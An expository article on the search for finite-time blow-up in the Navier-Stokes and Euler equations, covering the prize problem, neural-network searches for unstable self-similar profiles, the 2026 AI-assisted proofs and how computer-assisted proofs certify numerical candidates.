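# AI and human approaches to blow-up in the fluid equations: the June 2026 results and what followed

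## The equations, the prize question and the June 2026 report

The Navier-Stokes equations describe the motion of an incompressible fluid with internal friction, such as water. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters to predict the weather. Leonhard Euler presented the version without friction in 1755, and Claude-Louis Navier and George Gabriel Stokes added friction in the nineteenth century. For roughly ninety years mathematicians tried to decide whether a flow that starts out well-behaved must stay so or can develop a singularity, also called a blow-up, in which some quantity, such as the speed or the rate of spin, becomes infinite after a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a foundation that supports mathematical research, made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for an answer.

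On 11 June 2026, the journalist Joseph Howlett surveyed the attempts in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations*, published in Scientific American. He reported that new mathematics cast doubt on using artificial intelligence (AI) to search for a blow-up and suggested that human intuition about fluids might get further.

Within three months, proofs made with language models, a different kind of AI that learns from text, began to appear. On 8 September, OpenAI (2026) announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that its internal system had proved blow-up for the Navier-Stokes equations when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. In November, the mathematicians Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026) proved blow-up without an external force for the frictionless equations in *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations*.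 The same month, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster had done the same for Navier-Stokes. Both unforced proofs made heavy use of AI and were checked by computer.

A blow-up is a defect of the equations as a model. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, whereas real water consists of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast. Freiberger (2026), in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, reassured readers that the result does not affect practical uses of the equations and so does not make flying less safe.

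### The equations of motion

Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, the official description of the prize problem, states the equations for two unknowns. One is the velocity u(x, t) of the fluid at position x and time t, and the other is the pressure p(x, t). In vector notation, with ∇ standing for derivatives in space, they read

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

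div u = 0

The first line is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid, with the acceleration on the left and the forces on the right. The term ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point. The advection term (u·∇)u is the rate at which the parcel's velocity changes because it moves to places where the fluid has a different velocity. For example, water speeds up as it drifts from a wide stretch of river into a narrow one, even if the current at each point is steady.

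On the right, −∇p is the push from high pressure towards low. The term νΔu is friction, and the viscosity ν sets its strength. The Laplacian Δ measures how the velocity at a point differs from the average around it, so friction pulls each parcel towards the velocity of its neighbours. The last term, f, is an external force, such as gravity, that is given in advance. The second line makes the fluid incompressible, so as much fluid enters any small region as leaves it. When ν is zero, the Navier-Stokes equations become the Euler equations.

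At each instant, pressure takes whatever value keeps the fluid incompressible, rather than following a law of motion of its own, and that value depends on the velocity everywhere in the fluid. Howlett compares this to a swimming pool, where a person diving in at one end raises a buoy at the other. In *On putative self-similarity for incompressible 3D Euler*, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) see this as a reason for caution about local singularities that keep one shape as they form. Such singularities are common in compressible gases, where local interactions determine the motion, but the case for them is weaker in an incompressible fluid, where the distant flow also matters.

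A rough calculation shows when friction would prevent a blow-up. In a flow with typical speed V, typical size L and viscosity ν, the strength of advection is about V²/L and that of friction about νV/L², so the ratio of advection to friction is VL/ν. If the flow shrinks faster than it speeds up, this ratio falls towards zero and friction dominates. For the Navier-Stokes equations to blow up, the product of speed and size must therefore not fall to zero as the size does. The Euler equations don't have this condition, which is why many mathematicians looked for a blow-up there first.

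### Growth to infinity in a finite time

The simplest equation with a blow-up has a single unknown number x that depends on time:

dx/dt = x², with x(0) = 1

Its solution is x(t) = 1/(1 − t), which is 2 at t = 1/2, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and becomes infinite at t = 1. This happens because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Growth from 1 to 2 takes half a unit of time, from 2 to 4 a quarter, and from 4 to 8 an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit. With the equation dx/dt = x, every doubling takes the same amount of time, so x becomes enormous but is finite at every moment.

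In a fluid, the quantity that can feed on itself in this way is the vorticity ω, the curl of the velocity. At each point it is an arrow along the axis of the local spin, with a length proportional to the rate of spin. Taking the curl of the Euler equations without external force eliminates the pressure and leaves

∂ω/∂t + (u·∇)ω = (ω·∇)u

The left side is the change in vorticity that a moving parcel of fluid experiences. The right side is vortex stretching. Where the velocity increases along the axis of spin, it stretches a spinning column of fluid. The column's volume cannot change, so it becomes thinner and spins faster, as a skater does when she pulls in her arms. Since vorticity consists of derivatives of velocity, the right side is roughly vorticity multiplied by itself. Constantin and colleagues make this exact for a flow that keeps its shape as it intensifies. The flow's amplitude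 A obeys dA/dt = A², the same equation as above, so A(t) = 1/(T − t), where T is the time of the blow-up.

That calculation may not describe a real solution, because the stretching may point the wrong way for most of the fluid, or the flow may flatten out so that little stretching remains. In two dimensions there is no stretching, because the vorticity points out of the plane and the velocity does not vary in that direction. Each parcel of fluid keeps the vorticity it started with and, as Alpöge and colleagues note, smooth two-dimensional Euler flows therefore exist for all time. Fefferman warns that this gives no hint about three dimensions, because the main difficulties are absent in two.

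The Beale-Kato-Majda criterion, which takes its name from three mathematicians, turns the role of vorticity into a test. Take the largest magnitude of the vorticity anywhere in the fluid at each time, and add it up from time 0 to time T:

∫₀ᵀ max |ω(x, t)| dt

If this integral is finite, a smooth Euler flow continues smoothly past T, so a blow-up at T requires an infinite integral. Vorticity whose maximum grows like 1/√(T − t) becomes infinite at T, but the integral is only 2√T, so no smooth Euler flow can break down in this way. Growth like 1/(T − t) is not ruled out, because its integral diverges.

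The criterion does not require the speed to become infinite. In the Euler blow-up of Alpöge and colleagues, the velocity stays bounded while the vorticity at one point tends to infinity. According to Fefferman, however, any blow-up in the Navier-Stokes equations must make the velocity unbounded. Howlett's description of a blow-up as a flow of infinite speed therefore fits the prize problem but is too narrow for the Euler equations.

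### Terms for describing a blow-up

A flow is axisymmetric if it looks the same after any rotation about one fixed axis. Its velocity has one component outward from the axis, one along it and one around it, called the swirl. None of the three varies with the angle around the axis, so only two coordinates remain, the distance from the axis and the position along it. This greatly reduces the computation needed, because a grid with a thousand points in each direction has a million points instead of a billion.

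Without friction or external force, the circulation around a ring of fluid centred on the axis stays constant as the ring moves. Circulation is the velocity added up along the ring, which equals 2π times the radius times the swirl, so a ring that contracts to half its radius doubles its swirl. Swirl matters for blow-up because a classical result rules out blow-up in smooth axisymmetric flow without swirl.

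"Smooth" here means that the velocity can be differentiated any number of times. Some important results start from rougher flows, of class C^{1,α}. Such a velocity has a first derivative, and between any two points that derivative changes by at most a constant times the distance between them raised to the power α, where α is between 0 and 1. The function |x|^{1.1} is an example with α = 0.1. It has a first derivative everywhere, but its second derivative is infinite at x = 0. The smaller α is, the more abruptly the first derivative can change.

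Roughness in the starting data can change whether a flow blows up. Before 2026, Tarek Elgindi had proved that Euler flows in unbounded space can blow up from C^{1,α} starting data, for some small α. Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou had proved blow-up from smooth data, but inside a cylinder with a wall. Constantin and colleagues observe that every self-similar singularity reported for an incompressible fluid relied on a boundary or on a lack of smoothness in the vorticity, neither of which the prize problem allows.

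The question stops making sense if solutions are allowed too little smoothness. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that the Navier-Stokes equations always have weak solutions, which satisfy the equations only after averaging against smooth test functions and need not have derivatives. Fefferman notes that nobody knew whether these solutions are unique. Weak solutions of the Euler equations are not unique, since Vladimir Scheffer and later Alexander Shnirelman constructed some in which a fluid at rest begins to move with no outside force and then comes to rest again.

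A self-similar blow-up keeps one fixed shape, the profile, while it shrinks and intensifies. In terms of vorticity, near the point x₀ where the flow breaks down,

ω(x, t) = 1/(T − t) · Ω( (x − x₀) / (T − t)^γ )

Here Ω is the profile, and the similarity exponent γ sets how fast the pattern shrinks. The pattern's size is proportional to (T − t)^γ, and the fluid speed is proportional to (T − t)^{γ−1}. If γ is 1/2 and the time left falls by a factor of 100, the vorticity grows a hundredfold, the pattern shrinks to a tenth of its size, and the speed grows tenfold. With γ = 2/5, the pattern shrinks only to about a sixth of its size, and the speed grows about sixteenfold.

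The attraction of this form is that time disappears from the problem. If U and P are the profiles of velocity and pressure and y is the rescaled position, the Euler equations reduce to

(1 − γ)U + γ(y·∇)U + (U·∇)U + ∇P = 0, with div U = 0

The search for a flow that changes ever faster reduces to finding one fixed vector field U and one number γ. An exact solution describes a blow-up. If the solution is only approximate, the left side of the equation differs from zero by an amount called the residual, which researchers can try to make small using a computer.

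Some blow-ups have no self-similar profile. In *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades*, Laín-Sanclemente (2026) contrasts the "static" description that a profile gives with the layer cascade, the method of the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. A cascade consists of infinitely many layers of flow, each finer than the last, and the existing layers amplify each new one. This method controls the flow only at a sequence of separate scales, while a self-similar profile also gives control at every scale in between.

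### The prize question

Under Fefferman's description, a proof of any one of the four statements below settles the prize problem. All four concern a three-dimensional fluid with positive viscosity.

| Alternative | Where the fluid is | External force | What the solver must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded space | None | Every smooth starting velocity leads to a flow that stays smooth for all time |
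| B | Periodic space | None | Every smooth starting velocity leads to a flow that stays smooth for all time |
| C | Unbounded space | Smooth force allowed | For some smooth starting velocity and smooth force, no flow stays smooth for all time |
| D | Periodic space | Smooth force allowed | For some smooth starting velocity and smooth force, no flow stays smooth for all time |

In periodic space, the flow repeats after one unit of length in each direction, as if the fluid filled a box with opposite faces joined. Neither periodic nor unbounded space has walls. In unbounded space, the starting velocity and the force must fall off faster than any power of the distance, the force must also fade in time, and the total kinetic energy must stay bounded. These conditions rule out a breakdown caused by something infinitely far away. Periodic space has no infinitely distant region, so there the force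 need only fade in time.

The alternatives are not exact opposites, because A and B assume no force while C and D allow one. Since a force of zero counts as smooth, an unforced blow-up that met the other conditions would prove C or D and also disprove A or B. A blow-up that needs a force proves C or D but leaves open how the fluid behaves without one. OpenAI's September result is of this second kind. It shows that a fluid initially at rest develops a singularity under a smooth force, which establishes C and D.

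The force must be smooth, which rules out the trivial case of an infinite push producing an infinite speed. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, writes the equation of motion in the abstract form N(u) = f, where N(u) collects every term except the force. Any velocity u then solves the equation for some force, since one can compute N(u) and call the result f. But if u becomes infinite, the computed force will normally become infinite too. To prove C or D, a solver must find a singular flow in which acceleration, advection, pressure and friction each grow without limit yet cancel so precisely that the remainder stays smooth, even at the moment of blow-up.

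Fefferman also lists what mathematicians had proved about A and B. Both hold if the starting velocity is small enough, and both hold for some short time for any smooth starting velocity. Mathematicians had also proved that, for suitable weak solutions, the points in space and time where the velocity is unbounded cannot fill a curve that runs forward in time, so a singularity cannot appear at one place and persist there. The Euler equations are not on the prize list, although Fefferman calls the same four questions about them open and very important.

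The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated 11 September, that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its process for assigning credit is deliberately unhurried. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) of 4 December, it announced no prize award and named correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding as two principles behind the prize rules.

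### The June 2026 report

When Howlett wrote, some prominent mathematicians had begun to think the problem was close to a solution. He described a plan to find a blow-up of the Euler equations first and then put friction back. A version of this plan had worked for compressible fluids in 2022 and won Frank Merle the Breakthrough Prize in Mathematics.

Howlett's first piece of news was a September 2025 preprint by a group that included Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and worked with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He said their AI had simulated a frictionless fluid inside a cylinder and found a point near the wall where the speed appeared to be infinite. He added that a proof might take years and that the prize problem requires a fluid without walls. Fefferman had already given good reason for such caution when he warned that many computations seem to show an Euler blow-up,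 but that the equations are so numerically unstable that it is hard to draw reliable conclusions.

The second was the February 2026 theorem of Constantin and colleagues. In Howlett's summary, practically any axisymmetric blow-up of the Euler equations will not survive when friction is added back. "It doesn't look promising," Vlad Vicol, one of the three who proved the theorem, told him, and Merle agreed that the method does not work as it stands. Vicol also said that an Euler blow-up in unbounded space would be "an incredible achievement" and that the DeepMind programme might find one.

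Howlett's summary is broader than the theorem. Constantin and colleagues prove that γ is at least 1/2 for an axisymmetric blow-up that is self-similar throughout unbounded space and has a velocity profile with two continuous derivatives. With γ at 1/2 or above, one cannot treat friction as a vanishing correction. The theorem does not cover axisymmetric flows that are not self-similar, or flows against a wall. It applies equally to profiles found by hand and by a neural network, though the machine searches happened to be using the mathematical approach it rules out.

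Howlett presented the work of Steve Shkoller, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, and a lifelong surfer, as the human alternative. While an injury kept him out of the water in October 2025, Shkoller imagined a blow-up as a wave that fluid constantly enters and leaves, and spent a week sketching it on a tablet. In March 2026 he posted a proof of more than 100 pages that the Euler equations have a blow-up of this kind, which is not self-similar. Scott Armstrong of New York University told Howlett that Shkoller "appears to have done it". Howlett cautioned that other mathematicians would need months to check the proof, that it used shortcuts the prize problem does not allow, and that friction would probably destroy this blow-up too.

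Howlett based his judgement about AI on these pieces. Vicol had told him that a Navier-Stokes blow-up would have to come from some interplay between viscosity and flow. Finding it, Howlett wrote, might take an instinct for how fluids behave that is "too squishy" for the numbers inside "any current AI". He put this forward as a possibility, and his evidence for it was thin. Even if viscosity must play a part in the blow-up, it does not follow that only a person with a feel for water could find the right flow. Shkoller's proof shows that physical intuition can lead to a new kind of Euler blow-up, but Howlett expected that blow-up to fail once viscosity was restored. The phrase "any current AI" also covers language models, which he had earlier said have little in common with DeepMind's system, and he reported no attempt to use one on the problem.

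## Numerical searches for blow-up, from simulation to neural networks

For decades, the usual way to look for a blow-up was to choose a starting flow and simulate it on a computer until some quantity appeared to grow without bound. This produced many false alarms. Luo and Hou (2013), in *Potentially Singular Solutions of the 3D Incompressible Euler Equations*, trace most of them to grids that were too coarse or to faulty extrapolation. In 1993, for example, Robert Kerr predicted that a flow starting from two vortex tubes would blow up at time 18.7. Hou and a colleague later repeated the calculation at higher resolution and found no singularity up to time 19.

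### The Luo-Hou cylinder

The simulation that Guo Luo and Thomas Hou published in 2013 has held up. It models a frictionless fluid in a cylinder of radius 1, with a flow that repeats along the axis. At the start the fluid only swirls, fastest near the wall, with the upper half turning one way and the lower half the other. There is no swirl in the plane between the halves.

Swirling fluid presses outwards, so the pressure on the wall is higher where the fluid swirls fast than at the middle plane. This pressure difference drives fluid along the wall towards the middle plane from above and below. The two streams collide there and turn towards the axis. Each stream carries its own swirl with it, so the direction of rotation reverses over an ever shorter distance. The sharper reversal strengthens the streams, which shortens that distance further.

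The vorticity grows fastest on the ring where the middle plane meets the cylinder's wall, which is a point in cross-section. Luo and Hou used a grid that contracted around this point as the flow did. By time 0.003505 the maximum vorticity had grown 300-million-fold, and they predicted a singularity at about T = 0.0035056. The velocity stayed bounded, but the maximum vorticity grew roughly in proportion to (T − t)^(−5/2), fast enough for the Beale-Kato-Majda integral to diverge.

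No simulation can run all the way to the predicted blow-up. The active region shrinks roughly as the cube of the time left, so each halving of that time requires a grid eight times finer in each direction, and infinitely many halvings remain. Eventually the flow becomes too fine for any computer to resolve, and the data up to that point cannot rule out that the vorticity levels off afterwards. Hou and Jiajie Chen removed this doubt in 2022 with a computer-assisted proof.

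Luo and Hou also saw that the flow near the ring kept the same cross-sectional shape as it shrank. Chae and Tsai (2014), in *Remark on Luo-Hou's ansatz for a self-similar solution*, showed that if the profile decays fast enough with distance, the equations force it to be zero everywhere. A self-similar form can therefore hold only in a region that shrinks onto the ring, or with a profile that behaves differently far away. Later searches allow the velocity profile to grow slowly with distance and leave cutting it off to a proof.

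### Why unstable singularities matter

A computer rounds off numbers, so a blow-up that appears in a simulation must survive small disturbances. Mathematicians call such a blow-up stable. An unstable one forms only from exactly the right starting flow. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who led much of the neural-network work and later co-wrote the unforced Euler proof, compares an unstable blow-up to a pen balanced on its tip. If a deviation from the blow-up doubles every time the remaining time halves, it is about a billion times larger after thirty halvings, and the flow no longer follows the blow-up.

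Many mathematicians expect any singularities of the Euler and Navier-Stokes equations in a fluid without walls to be unstable, in which case simulations would miss them.

Mathematicians were also interested in unstable profiles because they hoped the more unstable ones would survive friction in incompressible fluids. This happens in compressible fluids, where the blow-up finishes before friction has much effect. *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (Wang, Bennani and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to find a sequence of Euler profiles with more and more unstable directions.

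### How the neural-network search works

The new method searches directly for the profile and exponent of a self-similar blow-up. "There's no time, so you don't care that it's unstable," Buckmaster says in Quanta Magazine's *Using AI, Mathematicians Find Hidden Glitches in Fluid Equations*.

In *Asymptotic self-similar blow-up profile for three-dimensional axisymmetric Euler equations using neural networks* (2022), Wang, Lai, Gómez-Serrano and Buckmaster used this approach to find the profile of the Luo-Hou blow-up. The same four researchers, working with a team at Google DeepMind and others, applied an improved version to unstable singularities in the September 2025 preprint.

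The Boussinesq equations show how the method works. They describe a two-dimensional fluid in which the temperature θ acts as buoyancy. With the time of blow-up set to 1, the team looks for a velocity u and a temperature θ of the form

u = (1 − t)^λ U(y), θ = (1 − t)^(λ−1) Θ(y), where y = x/(1 − t)^(1+λ)

Every term in the equations then contains the same power of 1 − t, which cancels. With Ω for the vorticity of the profile and V for (1 + λ)y + U, what remains is

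Ω + V·∇Ω = ∂Θ/∂y₁

(1 − λ)Θ + V·∇Θ = 0

div U = 0

The exponent here is λ rather than γ. In the preprint, the pattern's size is proportional to (1 − t)^(1+λ), and γ is the whole power, 1 + λ. For the Luo-Hou blow-up, λ is 1.9206, so γ is 2.9206. *Asymptotically self-similar blowup of the Hou-Luo model for the 3D Euler equations* (2021) gives 2.9215 for the exponent in Luo and Hou's own simulation, which agrees closely with the converted value.

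The team represented each unknown field of the profile with a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Because the profile extends to infinity, they first replaced position with two coordinates that stay between −1 and 1. They then multiplied the network's output by fixed factors to build in some of the profile's properties, leaving training to determine the rest of its shape. For the vorticity, one factor makes the profile antisymmetric about the middle, and another makes it fall off with distance at the rate the equations require.

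This kind of network, called a physics-informed neural network, is trained to satisfy an equation rather than to fit data such as labelled photographs, as most networks are. The computer substitutes the network's current output into the profile equations at thousands of points, measures how much the two sides differ at each point (the residual), and adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of the squared residuals. The team added the derivatives of the residual to this sum to prevent spikes between the points, and sampled more often where the residual was large. They also fixed the size of one field at a chosen point, because otherwise a profile of zero everywhere would satisfy the equations.

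The team built symmetry and decay into the networks and trained them to satisfy the equations of motion, but training may fall short. Brown University's *From the Lab* (2026) is therefore a little loose in describing such networks as having the laws of fluid motion built in from the start.

Smooth profiles seem to exist only for isolated values of the exponent λ. The reason is easiest to see in the Burgers equation, a one-dimensional model in which each piece of fluid keeps its speed until faster fluid catches up with slower fluid. *Discovery of Singularities in Partial Differential Equations Using Adaptive Numerical Discretizations* (Yang, Amoudruz and Koumoutsakos, 2026) uses this equation as a test because it has an exact solution. For positive U, the profile is −y = U + C·U^(1+1/λ), where C is a positive constant, and the values for negative U follow by antisymmetry. With λ = 1/2, the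 last term is a multiple of U³ and the profile is smooth. With λ = 0.4, the power is 3.5 and the fourth derivative becomes infinite at the origin. The profile is smooth only for λ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on.

A wrong exponent therefore appears as roughness at the origin. In the Boussinesq case, smoothness there requires λ = −3 − 2a, where a is the rate at which the velocity along the wall changes with distance from the origin. The computer can calculate a from the current profile and update λ during training. For λ = 1.92, a is −2.46. Because a is negative, fluid flows along the wall towards the origin from both sides, as in Luo and Hou's cylinder.

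The team also used a slower method, which they call funnel inference. They train the network with λ held fixed, record the largest residual near the origin, including its sign, and repeat with a slightly different λ. The next guess for λ is where a straight line through the two results crosses zero. For example, if the residual is 3 millionths at λ = 1.42 and 1 millionth at λ = 1.40, the next guess is 1.39. Treating λ as one more weight to train, as the team had done in 2022, worked for stable profiles but was unreliable for unstable ones.

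**The optimiser.** Standard training moves the weights a short way down the slope of the total error. The Gauss-Newton method instead approximates each residual by a linear function of the weights and solves for the step that minimises the sum of their squares. This requires a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which is feasible for the networks here, with between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of weights, but not for a language model with billions. On one test equation, the method reached a residual of about 10⁻⁸ in three hours on a single graphics processor.

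For some profiles, the team then trained a second network on the error left by the first. Because that error is small, the equation for it is nearly linear and much easier to solve. The second network lowered the residual on the simplest equation to about 10⁻¹³, close to the rounding limit of double-precision arithmetic.

Finally, the team counted the small disturbances of a profile that grow, excluding those that only shift the time or place of the blow-up. This count is the profile's order of instability, so a stable profile has order 0. The team considered only disturbances with the same symmetry as the profile and looked only for real growth rates, so the count may miss other unstable directions.

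### The September 2025 results

Wang and colleagues treated three systems, none of which is the three-dimensional Euler equations themselves.

| Equations | Setting | Profiles | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Córdoba-Córdoba-Fontelos (CCF) | One dimension | Stable and first unstable (both known before), second unstable (new) | About 10⁻¹³ for the known two, 10⁻⁷ for the new one |
| Incompressible porous media (IPM) | Two dimensions, with a wall | Stable and first three unstable (all new) | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
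| Boussinesq | Two dimensions, with a wall | Stable (known before), first three unstable (new), and a fourth that the team could not validate | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

The CCF equation is a one-dimensional model of the vorticity equation. Its vorticity moves with the fluid and stretches in proportion to its own strength, and the velocity at each point depends on the vorticity everywhere. The IPM equations describe fluid seeping through soil or rock under gravity, where the velocity depends directly on differences in density.

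The Boussinesq equations can stand in for the Euler equations in a cylinder. Near the wall, the square of the swirl acts like temperature in the Boussinesq equations, since both push the fluid in one direction. As the pattern shrinks onto the wall, the wall's curvature matters less and less, and the two systems eventually differ only by exponentially small terms. If swirl squared scales like temperature, the swirl is proportional to (1 − t)^((λ−1)/2). Dividing by the size of the pattern gives a vorticity that grows like (1 − t)^(−2.46), close to the power of −5/2 that Luo and Hou had measured.

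Press accounts differ from the preprint in several places. Howlett's account in Scientific American describes a simulated fluid with a point of apparently infinite speed, and both details are wrong. The profile equation contains no time, so the method does not simulate anything. The speed near the singular point is proportional to (1 − t)^λ, with λ positive, so it falls to zero there while the vorticity becomes infinite.

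Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems* lists the Euler and Boussinesq singularities as separate discoveries, although a single computation produced both. Quanta Magazine counts four new unstable candidates for Euler, including the one the team had not validated. Quanta also describes the CCF equations as having something like viscosity, but the profile equation the team solved has no friction term, although researchers do use the CCF model to study how much friction a blow-up can withstand.

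Ordinary viscosity damps a pattern of size L at a rate proportional to 1/L². Mathematicians also study weaker friction, with a rate of 1/L^α, where α is less than 2. In a self-similar blow-up, L is proportional to (T − t)^γ, so the damping rate grows like 1/(T − t)^(αγ), while the blow-up proceeds at a rate of 1/(T − t). The damping therefore grows more slowly than the blow-up if α is less than 1/γ. By this condition, the first unstable CCF profile, with γ = 1.606, should withstand friction up to α ≈ 0.62, and the second, with γ = 1.47, up to about 0.68. It is not known whether this model can blow up for α between 1/2 and 1, so the new profile extends the range in which a blow-up looks likely. For ordinary viscosity, where α = 2, the same condition requires γ below 1/2.

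### The line linking exponent and instability

For two of the three systems, the exponents follow a simple pattern. If n is the order of instability, then approximately

Boussinesq: λₙ = 1 + 1/(1.4187n + 1.0863)

IPM: λₙ = 1/(1.1459n + 0.9723)

The Boussinesq formula gives γ = 2.92 for the stable profile and 2.40, 2.25 and 2.19 for the first three unstable ones. The corresponding IPM values are 2.03, 1.47, 1.31 and 1.23. For CCF, three profiles were too few to show a pattern. The Burgers equation follows an exact law of this form, in which 1/λ takes the values 2, 4, 6 and so on.

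DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Discovering new solutions to century-old problems in fluid dynamics* (Wang and Blackwell, 2025), presents both patterns as straight lines in 1/λ and suggests that more unstable solutions lie further along them. For Boussinesq, however, the straight line is in 1/(λ − 1), so λ approaches 1 and γ approaches 2 as n increases. The profiles become less sensitive to viscosity as n grows, but if the formula holds, even the most unstable have γ far above the 1/2 required for ordinary viscosity, and the family never gets near Navier-Stokes.

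The formula is based on a few data points and applies to a fluid beside a wall, so it does not predict what happens without one. But it supports the view of Diego Córdoba, one of the two mathematicians who devised the layer cascade, who told Quanta Magazine that the new solutions "are unstable, but not that unstable".

### What a small residual shows

A small residual does not guarantee that a true solution is nearby, or even that one exists. The equation e^(−x) = 0 has no solution, yet its residual can be made as small as one likes by taking x large enough. Wang and Blackwell compare the largest errors in the work to predicting the Earth's diameter to within a few centimetres. This comparison describes the size of the residuals, but not how close the computed profiles are to exact ones.

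The team's next paper, *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (Wang, Léger and colleagues, 2025), shows that the gap can be large in practice. The team searched for a fourth unstable IPM profile with the standard method, running the training several times with the same λ and different random starting weights. Each run reached a residual of about 10⁻⁶, but the profiles differed from one another by about 10⁻⁴ on average and by 10⁻³ where the profile was steepest. At least some of them were therefore much further from any solution than their residuals suggested.

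The steep regions caused the problem because they produce large residuals, so training concentrates on them and neglects the origin, where the information about λ is. Giving these regions more weight made the problem worse, while reducing their weight about tenfold helped. The team therefore divided the residual by the local steepness of the profile. Separate runs then agreed to about 10⁻⁸, in line with their residuals.

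With this change, all three CCF profiles reached residuals of about 10⁻¹³, and the IPM profiles reached between 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹³. The λ of the second unstable CCF profile changed from 0.4703 to 0.4713, so the September value had been wrong in the third decimal even though its residual was only 10⁻⁷.

The paper also tested the straight line. It confirmed the fourth unstable IPM profile, with λ close to 0.2, about a tenth higher than the 0.18 given by the September formula. A new fit through all five points was again nearly straight, with slightly different coefficients. A search for a third unstable CCF profile found none for λ between 0.455 and 0.4713. One may still exist, because the profiles become so steep at lower values of λ that the method may not be able to resolve them.

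The searches can thus supply candidates, accurate exponents and patterns that suggest where to look next, but they cannot establish that a singularity exists. That requires proving that an exact solution lies near the approximate one and, for an unstable profile, that some starting flow leads to it. High precision makes such a proof easier, and the team considered 10⁻¹³ sufficient for CCF. Quanta's statement that the method had become about a billion times more accurate since its early days applies at best to that equation. For Boussinesq, the residual fell from about 10⁻³ to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸, a ten-thousand- to hundred-thousand-fold improvement.

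### The case for the method, and results in 2026

Javier Gómez-Serrano defends the networks as a tool of discovery. He told Brown University in August 2026 that, on the simpler equations, they detected candidates more successfully than any traditional method and found things nobody knew existed. He told Quanta that the simpler equations are a way to "isolate the technical difficulties one by one", starting with instability and leaving the absence of walls for later. According to Scientific American, he said at a colloquium in March 2026 that he did not care whether he found a blow-up with or without AI, and that he used AI because it let him go further.

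The unstable Boussinesq and IPM profiles support the first part of this case, since they were new and time-stepping simulations could hardly have found them. It is less certain that success on simple equations carries over to a fluid without walls. Córdoba, who was Gómez-Serrano's doctoral adviser, calls the unbounded fluid "a completely different animal". The search for a Navier-Stokes singularity was still going on when Brown published its profile of Gómez-Serrano in late August.

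The following month, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026) produced a candidate blow-up for Euler without walls in *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³*. They trained a network to find an axisymmetric profile that travels along the axis as it shrinks. Earlier attempts had usually required the flow to be symmetric about a middle plane, but their training never converged with that requirement. The search worked once they dropped it and let training determine the speed of travel. They set the exponent γ (λ in their notation) to 1/2. When they let training determine the exponent too, it settled close to 1/2, the lowest value that the theorem of Constantin and colleagues allows for a smooth axisymmetric profile.

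Their evidence is weaker than the evidence for the Boussinesq results. After converting the profile to piecewise polynomials, they proved with guaranteed rounding bounds that its residual is about 10⁻⁵ on average and 10⁻³ at worst. The worst-case figure is no better than the first Boussinesq search achieved in 2022. They also outlined a plan to prove that the profile is stable, which would establish a true blow-up, but many of the plan's inequalities still needed checking.

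The plan depends on disturbances dying out, while Wang and colleagues had expected singularities without walls to be unstable. The two views need not conflict, because a flow can be stable against axisymmetric disturbances and unstable against others. Success would also not have led directly to a result for Navier-Stokes. Ganeshram and colleagues accept that the two equations cannot share a profile at γ = 1/2, where friction is not negligible.

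In October 2026, Yang and colleagues at Harvard showed that the neural network is not needed, at least when the exponent is already known. They kept the profile equation, the residual and a Gauss-Newton optimiser, but represented the profile by polynomials on overlapping patches. On the first unstable CCF profile this took 13 seconds, against three hours for the network on the same type of processor, and the residual was far smaller. For the stable Boussinesq profile they reached a residual of about 10⁻⁸ near the origin. In both cases they took the exponent λ from earlier work, including the network searches. They recovered the exponents of the Burgers equation without being given them, but only after confining the search to an interval around each one. Their method has not yet produced a profile that the network searches had not already found.

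## Turning a numerical candidate into a proof

A small residual at sample points does not prove that an exact solution exists. As Shavit, Wang and Buckmaster (2026) point out in *Rigorously Certified Neural-Network Computation of Nonlinear Water Waves at Near-Machine Precision*, it limits neither the residual between those points nor the distance to an exact solution. A computer-assisted proof needs a guaranteed bound on the residual, including between the sample points, and a bound on how much solving the linearised equation (the equation for small corrections) can magnify an error. A fixed-point argument then uses these bounds to show that an exact solution exists near the numerical candidate.

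### The method on x² = 2

Take the equation x² = 2 and the approximation 1.414. Since 1.414² is 1.999396, the residual is 0.000604 in size. If the exact solution is 1.414 + h, then the correction h satisfies

2.828h + h² = 0.000604

For small h the square hardly matters, and 2.828h = 0.000604 is the linearised equation. Solving it means dividing by 2.828, so an error in the residual causes an error only about a third as large in h. Keeping the square and rearranging gives

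h = (0.000604 − h²)/2.828

A solution is a fixed point, a value of h for which the right side equals h. Suppose that h lies between −0.0003 and 0.0003. Then h² lies between 0 and 0.00000009, and the right side lies between 0.00060391/2.828 and 0.000604/2.828. A computer cannot store these quotients exactly, so it rounds the lower one down to 0.0002135 and the upper one up to 0.0002136. In this method, called interval arithmetic, the computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each number and always rounds outwards, so the true value stays between them.

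The right side therefore sends every h in the original interval to a point inside the same interval. It also shrinks the distance between any two points in the interval by a factor of at least 4,700. By a theorem of Stefan Banach, a map with both properties has exactly one fixed point. This proves, without using the value of √2, that x² = 2 has exactly one solution within 0.0003 of 1.414, and that this solution lies between 1.4142135 and 1.4142136.

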